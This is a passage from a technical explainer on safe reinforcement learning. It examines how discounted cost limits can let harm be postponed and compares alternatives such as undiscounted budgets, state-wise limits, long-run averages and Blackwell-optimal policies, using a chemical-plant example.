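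They can compute the highest probability of an exact hit for policies with finite memory, and the lowest probability for policies of any kind. Computing the highest probability for policies of any kind is still an open problem, because it would solve the original target problem. The same method works when an opponent controls some of the moves, if the player who wants the exact hit has finite memory.

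Infinite memory adds very little here in practice. A policy that stored the first 50 choices of the greedy sequence and spent nothing afterwards would fall short of a discounted sum of 3/2 by less than three billionths.

### How much this matters for safety

A reasonable safety requirement would limit total harm, not fix it at exactly 10 litres. Exact sums matter only at the boundary of a limit, where a total of 10 satisfies "at most 10" but violates "below 10". The river is in the same condition under both limits, so a verifier that misjudged an exact tie would not let through any extra harm. No instrument could confirm the tie either. The nearest possible totals above and below 25/6 differ by less than 0.00003 litres, which is less than a drop.

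Approximate methods avoid the problem by allowing a margin, here a hundredth of a litre below the limit, within which the verifier may give either answer. At λ = 0.9, with at most 1,000 litres a day, the amounts from day 132 on add less than 0.01 litres to the discounted total, so the verifier can ignore them.

Dynamical systems show a similar contrast. Their general reachability problem is undecidable, but *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that polynomial memory is enough to decide reachability when a system is robust, which roughly means that small disturbances do not change the answer.

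Exact ties may be common, because designers create them. A designer who wants to allow 1 litre a day at λ = 0.9 sets the limit at 10, and a policy that uses its full allowance every day then hits the limit exactly. Algorithms can already find ties of this kind, because the costs repeat. To produce a tie outside the known methods, a system would have to control its costs perfectly for ever without falling into a cycle.

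The open question matters more to people who build verification tools. To guarantee an exact verdict on every nondeterministic automaton, for any rational discount factor and with no margin, they would first have to solve the target problem. Until someone does, a tool that covers all these cases needs either a margin or a time limit after which it reports no answer.

Solving the target discounted-sum problem completely would not help with postponed harm. The drums comply by a wide margin, so a verifier can confirm that they comply without deciding whether a discounted sum exactly equals the target.

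## Can a limit on total harm, or one that applies afresh at every step, stop postponement?

A specification can forbid the drums, however long they hold, if it doesn't shrink the weight of late harm or if it measures that weight again every day. Four kinds of limit do this: a ban on harmful states, an undiscounted limit on total harm over the whole run, a discounted limit that must hold from every state the system can reach, and a deadline with a condition on the state the system ends in. All four forbid the million units of harm at step 5,000 (Harm A) and the 1,000 units at step 0 (Harm C). They differ in whether they forbid the leak of one unit every 100 steps (Harm B) and in how often a real system can meet them.

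### Banning harmful states

The strictest rule is that the system must never enter a harmful state. A milder rule caps the harm at each step, so that cₙ ≤ m for every n. Discounting can't weaken either rule. Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, observes that multiplying such a constraint by a power of the discount factor gives an equivalent one, because that power is always positive. The conditions cₙ − m ≤ 0 and λⁿ(cₙ − m) ≤ 0 therefore hold for exactly the same runs. Each step has its own limit, so a late harm can't use up an allowance left over from earlier steps.

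A verifier can't examine infinitely many steps one at a time, so it looks for an invariant, a set of states that the policy never leaves. It has to check that:

- the starting state is in the set;
- no state in the set is harmful;
- from every state in the set, every next state that can occur under the policy is also in the set.

If the system is in the set today, it will be there tomorrow, and so on for ever.

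Suppose the state of the chemical plant is the age in days of its oldest drum. The ages 0 to 99 include no spill, but age 99 leads to the spill at age 100, so the set fails the last check. Any smaller range of ages also fails, because the drums keep aging until they leave it. A policy that empties and replaces each drum at age 90 has an invariant, the ages 0 to 90. By checking these 91 states, the verifier covers every future day.

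An invariant must also exclude states where harm has not happened yet but no policy can prevent it. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is moving at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but it will under every policy. A safe policy must therefore start braking earlier.

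The largest invariant contains exactly the states from which some policy can avoid harm forever. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li and colleagues identify these states by the worst violation the best policy would ever incur, which must be zero or less. Their agent learns this value from data, so they test the safety of the trained policy instead of proving it. Safe actions can fall into separate groups. For example, a drone may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a policy that averages the two flies into it. Li and colleagues therefore train a type of policy that can represent both routes.

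If any positive cost counts as harmful, the ban forbids A, B and C. A cap of 10 units per step forbids A and C but permits B, and it also permits 10 units at every step for ever. Either way, the proof covers only the transitions in the world model and the states that someone labelled harmful. Gattami's agent learns by trial and error and doesn't know the constraints at first, so it cannot avoid breaking them while it learns. The method does converge to an optimal policy whenever one exists that satisfies the constraints.

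### A budget without discounting

An undiscounted budget B requires that

c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B for every n.

The system can carry the remaining allowance, b, from one step to the next. A harm of c reduces it to b − c. Under discounting, the remaining allowance also grew by a factor of d at each step, but here a step without harm leaves it unchanged.

With a budget of 10, Harm C exceeds the limit at once and Harm A exceeds it at step 5,000. The leak in Harm B uses up the budget with its tenth unit, at step 900, and exceeds it with its eleventh, at step 1,000. The arithmetic is also simpler than with discounting. If the plant spills whole litres, the balance can take only 11 values before the plant exceeds the budget, so a verifier needs 11 copies of each state of the plant and one state for failure. With discounting at λ = 0.99, the denominator of the exact allowance keeps growing.

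The budget also removes the reason to keep the old tank that seeps 99 litres a day. Replacing it spills 1,000 litres, so the plant can stay within a budget of 1,000 by replacing it today and spilling nothing afterwards. If the plant waits one day, it spills 1,099 litres in total, and if it never replaces the tank, the seepage exceeds the budget on the eleventh day. The plant must therefore replace the tank now to comply, whereas a discounted limit of 1,000 at λ = 0.9 would allow the tank to seep for ever.

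To use a budget well, a policy must take into account how much of it has been used. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that a policy without this information can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, because it must either act too cautiously or risk exceeding the budget. Even with the information, finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the cases get larger. The problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Each step offers an item, and taking it adds its value but uses up part of the limit. With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

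The problem is hard because many different totals can arise, and rounding reduces their number. On knapsack problems with fractional costs, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. A method that allowed overruns of up to 10% handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

Sootla and colleagues brought budgets of this kind into deep reinforcement learning in 2022. Their equations include a discount factor for safety costs, but they set it to 1 in all experiments with their own method. They prove that the budget holds with probability one if breaking it carries an infinite penalty and the optimal policy has finite cost. In practice they used a large finite penalty.

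In a pendulum swing-up task, agents trained with the method of Sootla and colleagues stayed within the budget in every test episode, while agents with a limit on average cost sometimes exceeded it. In a harder navigation task, the method's agents exceeded the budget in a few episodes. Raising the penalty to 100 made overruns rarer, but they increased again at 10,000, which Sootla and colleagues attributed to numerical problems. Their method did not address overruns during training.

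A more recent method limits the amount by which costs exceed the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, require that

E[max(X − b, 0)] ≤ 0,

where X is the total cost of an episode and b is the budget. Cheap episodes cannot offset expensive ones, because an episode below the budget counts as zero. The user can choose the budget after training, since the agent practises with many different ones.

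Moghimi and Ávila Pires also compared discounted and undiscounted ways of tracking the budget, and the discounted version did substantially worse than every other variant. They suggest this is because benchmarks set limits on undiscounted totals, and because discounted tracking inflates early costs exponentially, so the agent has to learn to act over a much wider range of balances.

The results for a simulated car with a budget of 25 show how far training still falls short of a firm limit:

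| What the agent learned under | Average reward | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on average cost, without seeing its balance | 36.7 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| A limit on excess, with many budgets | 33.3 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| A limit on excess, with this budget only | 30.1 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

If at least c units of harm occur in every K steps whatever the policy does, the total on an endless run eventually exceeds any budget, and better training can't prevent this. For example, a plant that cannot avoid losing one drop a day exceeds a ten-litre budget after about 550 years. The total also exceeds any budget if each step carries a fixed, unavoidable chance of some harm, because the harm then keeps recurring with probability one. Only harms that shrink fast enough, such as 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, can continue for ever within a budget of 10.

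If spills are measured in whole litres, every run that stays within a total budget has a last spill, after which the system must stay in harmless states for ever. A budget for an endless run therefore needs an invariant too. A regulator could instead renew a 10-litre budget each year, but the plant could then spill 10 litres in the last week of December and 10 more in the first week of January. Applying the budget to any 365 consecutive days prevents this, but still permits 10 litres a year for ever.

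### A discounted limit that starts afresh

It is possible to keep the discount factor and still stop postponement. The limit must then hold from every state the system can reach:

cₙ + λcₙ₊₁ + λ²cₙ₊₂ + … ≤ θ for every n.

In terms of the remaining allowance, the rule caps the account at its opening balance:

g′ = min(θ, d(g − c)).

Clean days can restore what the plant has spent, but they can't build up an allowance larger than θ.

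A single harm above θ breaks this limit whenever it comes, because it has a weight of 1 when measured from its own step. The drum policy breaks the limit even before the drums leak. On day 57 the spill is still 43 days away but counts as 10.8 litres, which is over the limit of 10. Since the policy is certain to reach day 57, a verifier would reject it on day 0.

The limit forbids A and C but permits B for ever. Measured from any leak, the discounted sum of Harm B is 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or 1.58. For a constant cost of c per step the sum is c/(1−λ), so the highest rate that the limit tolerates is

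c = θ(1−λ),

which is 0.1 units per step at λ = 0.99 and θ = 10.

An uneven pattern of harm can't do much better. Write Vₙ for the discounted sum from step n onwards, so that cₙ = Vₙ − λVₙ₊₁. Adding up N steps gives a total cost of

V₀ + (1−λ)(V₁ + … + V_N₋₁) − λV_N.

Every V is between zero and θ, so the total harm is at most θ + (N−1)(1−λ)θ. Over a million steps that is about 100,010 units, only slightly more than the 100,000 from a steady leak. The ordinary discounted limit sets no such bound, because the amount of harm it allows can grow without limit as the harm is postponed.

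The discount factor now determines how much slow harm the limit permits. As λ approaches 0, the limit becomes a cap on the harm at each step, and as λ approaches 1, it becomes a cap on total undiscounted harm. At λ = 0.999, the discounted sum counted from each leak onward in Harm B is 10.5, so a limit of 10 forbids Harm B.

Slow harm can still add up to more than the one-off harm that would end it. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the discounted sum must stay within 995 from every state. The old tank may then seep 99 litres a day forever, because the discounted sum is only 990. But the limit forbids replacing the tank, which would spill 1,000 litres once.

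For a known finite system, dynamic programming already gives the worst discounted sums that a verifier needs. For the tank, these were 25.3 from the sound state, 27 from the worn state and 30 from the leaking state. A limit of 26 holds if the tank always starts sound, but it fails from the worn state. To hold from all three states, the limit must be at least 30.

Ma and colleagues approximate this by learning a separate penalty weight for each state. The weight goes to zero where the policy is comfortably within the limit, settles at a finite value where it only just complies, and grows without bound where no policy can comply, so it also helps identify those last states. Formally, though, their requirement covers only the states where an episode may begin, not every state it may reach later. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)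 proposes a more stable way to learn such weights.

A limit on the expected sum from each state still permits disasters that give no warning. Suppose every step has a one in 10,000 chance of a harm of 1,000 units. The expected discounted sum is always 10, so the policy complies, but the harm has a 63% chance of occurring within 10,000 steps.

### A deadline and a final state

A limit with a deadline can count every cost in full, but it has to account for what the system leaves behind. One way is to require that

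c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N₋₁ + F(s_N) ≤ B,

where F(s_N) is an upper bound on all the harm that can still follow from the final state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes a similar final term in its formula for the reward of a finite task, and points out that discounting is optional for such tasks.

Suppose the controller's contract ends on day 50 with the drums still in the ground. The plant has spilled nothing by then, but F is 1,000 litres, so the policy fails a limit of 10 that it would meet without F. A final term would also have penalized the language model in the earlier example for leaving the drum inspection out of its maintenance schedule.

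Predictive control makes a short plan safe indefinitely by restricting the state in which it ends. At every step, the controller searches for a harmless N-step plan that ends in a set of states from which a known backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. It carries out the first action and plans again. If the model is accurate, the controller always has a plan available, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and add one action from the backup controller.

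Yun and colleagues rely on this argument for their drone. A large invariant becomes very hard to describe explicitly as the number of variables grows, and the drone has ten. They prove safety only for the small region that their learned backup policy is meant to reach, and they simulate the policy from the current state to check that it would bring the drone there safely within a time T. The states that pass this check form an invariant, so the learned policy itself doesn't need to be proved safe. A longer T gives a larger invariant but adds more constraints to solve at each step. The guarantee assumes that the drone's dynamics are known and deterministic.

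Georgiev and colleagues recommend counting real costs, such as time, energy or money, and adding an action that ends the task at the goal, after which no more costs are counted. An endless cycle then has an infinite total cost, so the best policy always reaches the goal if the robot can. For their robot on a line, an undiscounted limit of 15 permits the walk to the goal and forbids staying at the wall for more than 15 steps. The discounted limit of 11 forbade the walk and permitted the longer stay.

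The method works because the robot's costs stop at the goal. A plant manager could declare the task over on day 50 while the drums were still rusting, so the definition of the task's end has to require that the plant has emptied them.

Suppose a specification includes a deadline at step 1,000, a limit of 10 and a final state from which no harm can follow. Harms A and C violate it. The leak in Harm B has added exactly 10 units by the deadline, so Harm B complies only if the leak stops then.

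The table shows the verdicts, with the ordinary discounted limit for comparison. The limit is 10 in every row except the one for the ban, and λ is 0.99.

| Specification | A | B | C | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted limit from the start only | permits | permits | forbids | Any finite harm that comes late enough |
| Ban on all harmful states | forbids | forbids | forbids | Harm missing from the model or from the definition |
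| Undiscounted budget | forbids | forbids from the eleventh unit | forbids | Up to 10 units in all, at any time |
| Discounted limit from every reachable state | forbids | permits | forbids | 0.1 units per step for ever |
| Deadline at step 1,000 with a harmless final state | forbids | forbids unless it stops after ten units | forbids | Up to 10 units before the deadline |

### When no policy can comply

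The main objection to firm limits is that a real system may be unable to meet them. Sootla and colleagues concede that requiring a constraint to hold with probability one can be too restrictive. Plant B has a one in a billion chance of leaking each day, so it violates a ban on leaks under every policy. The old tank raises the same problem without any uncertainty, because a budget of 10 litres rules out both keeping it and replacing it. A specification that rejects every policy can't be used to choose between a careful operator and a careless one.

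A common reply is to limit the probability of a violation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees safety with high probability while an agent explores, provided that a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, describes the system's behaviour. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) describe a shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that is guaranteed to keep the probability of reaching bad states within a limit if the designer knows the part of the dynamics that matters for safety.

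Like the limit that Geibel and Wysotzki used, these limits don't favour late harm, but on an endless run they reject Plant B, which is certain to leak eventually. Its chance of leaking within a century is about 0.004%, so a limit of 0.01% per century would accept it. Such a limit doesn't count leaks after the century ends, unless it too applies afresh at every step. If the chance of a leak within the *next* century must be at most 0.01% on every day, drums that are sure to fail in year 101 break the limit by the end of the first year. A constant chance of up to about 2.7 in a billion per day meets this limit for ever.

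Bad luck can still make the renewed limit impossible to meet. If a drum might corrode overnight so badly that a leak becomes likely, no policy can keep the chance of a leak low from every state that might arise. The designer then has to either apply the limit only from the start or accept a small chance of entering such states.

Probability limits ignore the size of a harm. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best policy under such a limit can exceed a budget by any amount in the runs where it fails. The limit on expected excess accounts for size. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small positive tolerance in training, partly because the expected excess can never fall below zero. With a tolerance of zero, no policy could stay strictly below the limit, which makes training harder. With a tolerance of 0.1 units, a harm of a million units can have a probability of at most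 about one in ten million, whether it comes early or late.

A designer could also work out which limits are achievable before setting one. Yu and colleagues cite a method by Castellano and colleagues (2022) that learns the smallest limit a system can meet. The method applies to tasks that end and to damage that either happens or doesn't. It can guarantee its result after a known number of samples only if it has a lower bound on the probability of every possible event. The learner that tried to tell Plant A from Plant B needed the same information.

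When no policy can comply, a specification can still rank the possible failures. In states outside the invariant, Li and colleagues minimise the worst future violation instead of pursuing reward, though they don't guarantee that the system will recover. Their training method discounts later violations, so it favours the later of two equally severe failures. Some incentive to postpone harm therefore remains in the states where the firm limit no longer applies.

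## Can long-run averages, or discount factors close to one, give distant harm its weight?

The long-run average gives every step the same weight, so it might seem to solve the problem of discounting. It is the limit of

(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N₋₁)/N

as N grows. A spill on day 100 affects it exactly as much as a spill on day 0. But if a spill happens only once, the effect is zero in both cases.

Suppose a specification requires the long-run average harm per step to be at most 0.1. The million units of harm at step 5,000 (Harm A) give an average of 100 after 10,000 steps, 1 after a million steps and 0.001 after a billion. In the limit the average is 0, as it is for the 1,000 units at step 0 (Harm C). One unit every 100 steps (Harm B) averages 0.01. The specification therefore permits all three test harms, even Harm C, which the discounted limit forbade. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out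 in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that a long-run average ignores anything a policy collects in finite time.

The average does reflect harm that recurs too often. One unit every five steps averages 0.2, which breaks the limit whether the harm starts at step 0 or at step ten million. The chemical plant's old tank seeps 99 litres a day, so the long-run average is 99 if the plant never replaces the tank and 0 if it eventually does. A policy that minimises the average must therefore replace the tank at some point, but it can delay for any finite time, even a thousand years, without raising the average.

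Even a disaster that recurs forever can leave the long-run average unchanged if the gaps between occurrences keep growing. If 1,000 units of harm fall at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, about √N disasters have happened after N steps, so the average harm per step is about 1,000/√N, which tends to zero. A policy that can count without limit can produce this pattern, but a policy with finite memory in a finite system cannot, because any harm that keeps recurring there does so at a steady rate.

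### Making a single harm last

An average can register a one-off harm if the penalty continues afterwards. Chichilnisky's criterion needed the same condition to protect the river from a single spill. Suppose we attach a small machine to the plant, with the states *clean* and *spilled*. It moves to *spilled* at the first spill, stays there, and adds a penalty of one unit at every later step. The drums then incur no penalty until day 100 and one unit a day from then on. Their long-run average is 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.1.

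If chance decides whether the drums fail, the expected average is the probability that they ever fail. A limit of 0.1 permits at most a 10% chance of a spill, however late it comes. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on error states has the same effect, and neither limit depends on the size of the spill.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that every ω-regular requirement, a class that includes "never" and "eventually", can be translated into a reward machine, a finite-state device that follows the system and issues a reward at every step. Any policy with the highest long-run average reward then also has the highest probability of meeting the requirement. The construction doesn't use the transition probabilities. No such translation into discounted rewards exists in general, even if the rewards can depend on memory.

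With a long-run average, the reward needs memory of past moves. Le and colleagues show this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, one visit has no effect on the average, so a car that never refuels scores as well as one that refuels once. A machine with three states can track whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one, and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

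The general construction must also avoid rewarding the mere possibility of meeting a requirement. Suppose the plant must keep inspecting its drums for ever. If the machine gave a reward of 1 whenever further inspections were possible, a plant that could always inspect but never did would average 1. Le and colleagues therefore select small groups of states, with one fixed action in each state, such that following those actions for ever meets the requirement. Only runs that eventually keep to one of these groups have an average reward of 1. The machine has to read the system's own states and actions, because Alur and colleagues had shown that a machine that reads only labels such as "spill" is not always enough.

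### Learning when mistakes are permanent

After translating an objective into average rewards, one must still learn a good policy. Le and colleagues note that average-reward objectives, like temporal ones, are not PAC-learnable. Their algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems and converges to an optimal policy, but it gives no finite number of samples after which the user can stop.

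Each update of a discounted estimate shrinks its error by a factor of λ. The update for averages has no such factor, which is part of the difficulty. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that this update is not a contraction under any measure of distance, so repeating it need not bring two different estimates closer together.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, give a finite guarantee for systems in which every state can be reached from every other. With S states, A actions, tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the number of samples needed is proportional to

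S × A × D × log(SA/δ)/ε².

Here D is the diameter, the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the quickest route. They also prove that no method with a sampling plan fixed in advance can do better by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm runs without D, but a user needs D to work out how many samples are enough. If solvent never leaves the river's sediment, no policy leads back to the clean state, so D is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

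Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, deal directly with irreversible decisions, such as a robot's descent of a slope too steep to climb again. Their algorithm requires the set of states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. It divides the system into regions in which the agent can always return to where it was, learns the best average reward in each region, and then learns which region to settle in. After some finite time, every policy it produces has the best possible average reward, though the user cannot tell when that time has come.

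Yu and Heidt acknowledge that the basic version can perform poorly before it reaches its final region. This follows from the objective, since a route that spills 1,000 litres on the way has the same long-run average as one that spills nothing. In their experiments, two extensions performed better on the way.

### Raising the discount factor

A designer could instead keep the discounted sum and raise λ. Suppose a policy can gain one unit now by causing a harm of H units n steps later. A policy that minimises discounted cost refuses if λⁿH is greater than 1, which means that

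λ > H^(−1/n).

For a million units of harm at step 5,000, λ must be above 1,000,000^(−1/5,000), or about 0.9972. The table gives the factor needed for other delays:

| Delay of the harm | λ must exceed | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.9727 | 37 steps |
| 5,000 steps | 0.9972 | 362 steps |
| 50,000 steps | 0.99972 | 3,620 steps |
| 500,000 steps | 0.999972 | 36,200 steps |

The horizon can be about 14 times shorter than the delay because the harm is a million times larger than the gain. For a harm of ten units at step 5,000, the horizon would have to be about 2,170 steps.

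No fixed discount factor gives distant harm enough weight at every delay. At λ = 0.9999, the policy still accepts the trade if the million units of harm come more than about 138,000 steps later.

### Optimal for every factor close enough to one

In 1962 David Blackwell proposed a criterion that avoids choosing a single factor. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. He proved that every decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

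The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik present it, compares policies that choose actions from the current state alone. There are finitely many such policies, and the discounted value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor λ. From any starting state, the values of two policies are therefore either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Above the largest of these discount factors, taken over all pairs of policies and all starting states, the ranking of the policies does not change.

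A Blackwell-optimal policy has the best possible long-run average. One-off harms, which the average ignores, also count in choosing among policies with equal averages. Such a policy would therefore not cause a million units of harm for a gain of one, whatever the delay. But to find it by discounting, a designer has to know how close to one the discount factor must be, and this depends on the system.

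Testing a few discount factors will not reveal the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value at discount factor λ is 6λ − 8λ². The third gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. The first option is best when λ is below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, except at 3/4, where it ties with the third. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that which of two policies is better can switch any number of times as λ increases. A policy that is optimal at both 0.9 and 0.99 may therefore not be optimal at 0.999.

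Random transitions can put the threshold extremely close to one, even in a small system. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs a process that can be restated as a plant with six safety barriers. Each day that all six are intact, the plant may take a shortcut that saves one unit but carries a one in ten chance that the first barrier fails. If it does, the next barrier has a one in ten chance of failing on each following day; otherwise engineers restore them all. Once all six have failed, the plant leaks one unit a day forever.

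Each shortcut has a one in a million chance of leading straight to the permanent leak. At λ = 0.99 the leak has a discounted penalty of about 100 units, so the expected penalty of a shortcut is about 0.0001 units, while the shortcut saves 1. The optimal policy therefore takes the shortcut whenever it can, which makes the permanent leak certain eventually. The policy changes only when λ exceeds about 0.999999, and each additional barrier multiplies the necessary horizon by ten.

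General bounds on the threshold use only the number of states, the size of the costs and the common denominator of the probabilities. They have improved enormously since Grand-Clément and Petrik's. The bound from Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, was much lower, and Allamigeon and colleagues lowered it again. For the plant with six barriers, which has seven states, the formulas give:

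| Source | Effective horizon that is certain to be enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 10²⁷⁴ steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues | about 10²⁰ steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | about 280 million steps |
| Actual threshold | about 1 million steps |

Further improvement is limited, because in this family of examples the threshold approaches one exponentially fast as states are added. Systems without randomness can need shorter horizons, but Allamigeon and colleagues show that those horizons can still grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

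A threshold that guarantees only the best long-run average can be lower. Boone's *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a bound on the discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy also has the best long-run average. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, however, computing this bound requires the average-optimal policies, which the designer was trying to find.

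The threshold is also very sensitive to the measured rate of seepage. Replacing the plant's old tank spills 1,000 litres, and keeping it lets c litres seep out each day, so replacement is better when λ is above 1 − c/1,000. If c is 99 litres, the threshold is 0.901. If c is one millilitre, it is 0.999999. If the tank doesn't seep at all, keeping it is best at every discount factor. No finite set of noisy measurements can show that c is exactly zero rather than extremely small.

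Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, study this problem for learners in systems where every state remains reachable. The algorithm treats policies as tied if their estimated averages are close enough, and it tightens that tolerance as data accumulate. Its probability of recommending a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal tends to zero. But a learner can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies a pair of optimality equations, one for the average and one for the costs along the way. Otherwise, it may have the right policy without being able to confirm it.

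### The price of a long horizon

Learning takes more samples when the discount factor is higher. Zurek and Chen show that, for a fixed error in the total, the number of samples needed for a discounted problem is proportional to the cube of the effective horizon. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that number by a thousand, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999999, as the plant with six barriers requires, multiplies it by a trillion. If the permitted error could grow in proportion to the horizon, the number of samples would grow only in proportion to the horizon. But a one-off harm does not get larger when the horizon does, so a learner that must not miss it needs the fixed error.

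Computation also slows as λ approaches one. Dynamic programming needs 66 rounds to reduce its error a thousandfold at λ = 0.9, about 690 at 0.99, and 6.9 million at 0.999999. When the model is known exactly, though, linear programming avoids most of this slowdown, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write λ, and 0.999999 has only six. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to compute Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time.

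Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, report that deep learning algorithms typically break down when the discount factor gets too close to one. They also prove that a standard guarantee that each update improves the policy becomes meaningless as the factor approaches one. Their alternative optimises average reward directly, and it clearly outperformed the discounted version on the hardest simulated robot tasks they tried. An average-reward learner still has to look far ahead, so *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) divides the sampling among several agents.

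### Weights that fade more slowly

The weights need not shrink by the same factor at every step. Consider the weights

(K/(K+n))²

at step n, for some fixed K. With K = 1 these are the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With K = 1,000 they add up to about 1,000, the same as geometric weights at λ = 0.999, but they fade much more slowly. At step 5,000 the weight is 1/36, compared with about 1/150 for the geometric weights. At step 50,000 it is about 1/2,600, compared with 2 × 10⁻²².

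The horizon also grows as the agent gets older. At step n, about half of the remaining weight lies in the next K + n steps. With K = 1,000, that is 1,000 steps for a new agent and 10,000 steps for an agent at step 9,000. A harm 5,000 steps away has 1/36 the weight of a present harm for the new agent, but 4/9 for the older one. With a constant discount factor, this ratio stays the same as the agent ages.

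Marcus Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) considers general sequences of weights. It rescales the weights at each age so that the remaining ones add up to 1, then compares the resulting score of the future with the long-run average. The two approach the same number as the agent ages, provided that both converge. Here the horizon grows in proportion to age, so if either converges, the other does too. The rescaled weight of a single harm at a fixed distance eventually shrinks towards zero, because the total weight is spread over an ever longer future, but it may rise first. With K = 1,000, the rescaled weight of a harm 5,000 steps away rises until the agent reaches step 4,000 and then falls.

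### Keeping to a plan

Slowly fading weights can make an agent abandon its own plans, depending on whether each weight is assigned to a date or to a delay. Suppose the plant uses the weights with K = 1 and can repair its drums on day 10 or later. A repair on day 10 spills 10 litres, and each further day of waiting doubles the spill.

On day 0, a repair on day 10 has a weighted cost of 10/121, or 0.083, and a repair on day 12 has a weighted cost of 40/169, or 0.237, so the plant plans to repair the drums on day 10. If it restarts the weights on day 10, giving that day weight 1 and day 12 weight 1/9, repairing at once costs 10 and waiting two days costs 4.4, so it waits. On day 12 it makes the same comparison, with four times as much solvent at stake, and waits again. It always plans to repair the drums two days later and never does.

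If the weights instead belong to dates, day 10 still has weight 1/121 when it arrives, day 12 still has 1/169, and the plant carries out the repair. Tor Lattimore and Hutter give the general condition in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). An agent's plans remain stable if the weights it uses at different ages agree about all future steps, apart from multiplication by a constant. This rules out most schemes in which the agent starts its weights afresh at every step:

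| Scheme | Does the agent revise its plans? |
|---|---|
| Constant discount factor, restarted at every step | No |
| Slowly fading weights tied to dates | No |
| Slowly fading weights restarted at every step | Yes |
| Full weight for the next 50 days and none afterwards | Yes |
| A discount factor that rises with age and applies to the whole future | Yes |

With the 50-day window, the spill from drums that will rust through on day 100 isn't counted when the plant buries them. The spill enters the window on day 51, and digging the drums up may then score better than leaving them buried. This change of plan is an improvement if the drums can still be dug up.

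### What each method ignores

For comparison, suppose the long-run average is at most 0.1 and both weighted sums are at most 10. The geometric weights use λ = 0.999, and the slower-decaying weights use K = 1,000.

| Limit | Harms A, B and C | Permits a single harm of a million units | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | permits all three | at any step | Any harm that stops, and recurring harm whose gaps keep growing |
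| Discount factor of 0.999 | forbids all three | from step 11,508 | Harm many horizons away, with a delay that grows with the logarithm of its size |
| Slowly fading weights | forbids all three | from about step 315,000 | Still later harm, with a delay that grows with the square root of its size |

The slower weights protect a much longer period than the geometric ones, although both add up to about 1,000 and permit a steady leak of about 0.01 units per step. But neither the slower weights nor any discount factor below one protects as fully as a firm limit on total harm. If the plant's drums held their 1,000 litres for 25 years instead of 100 days, they would comply with all three limits in the table.
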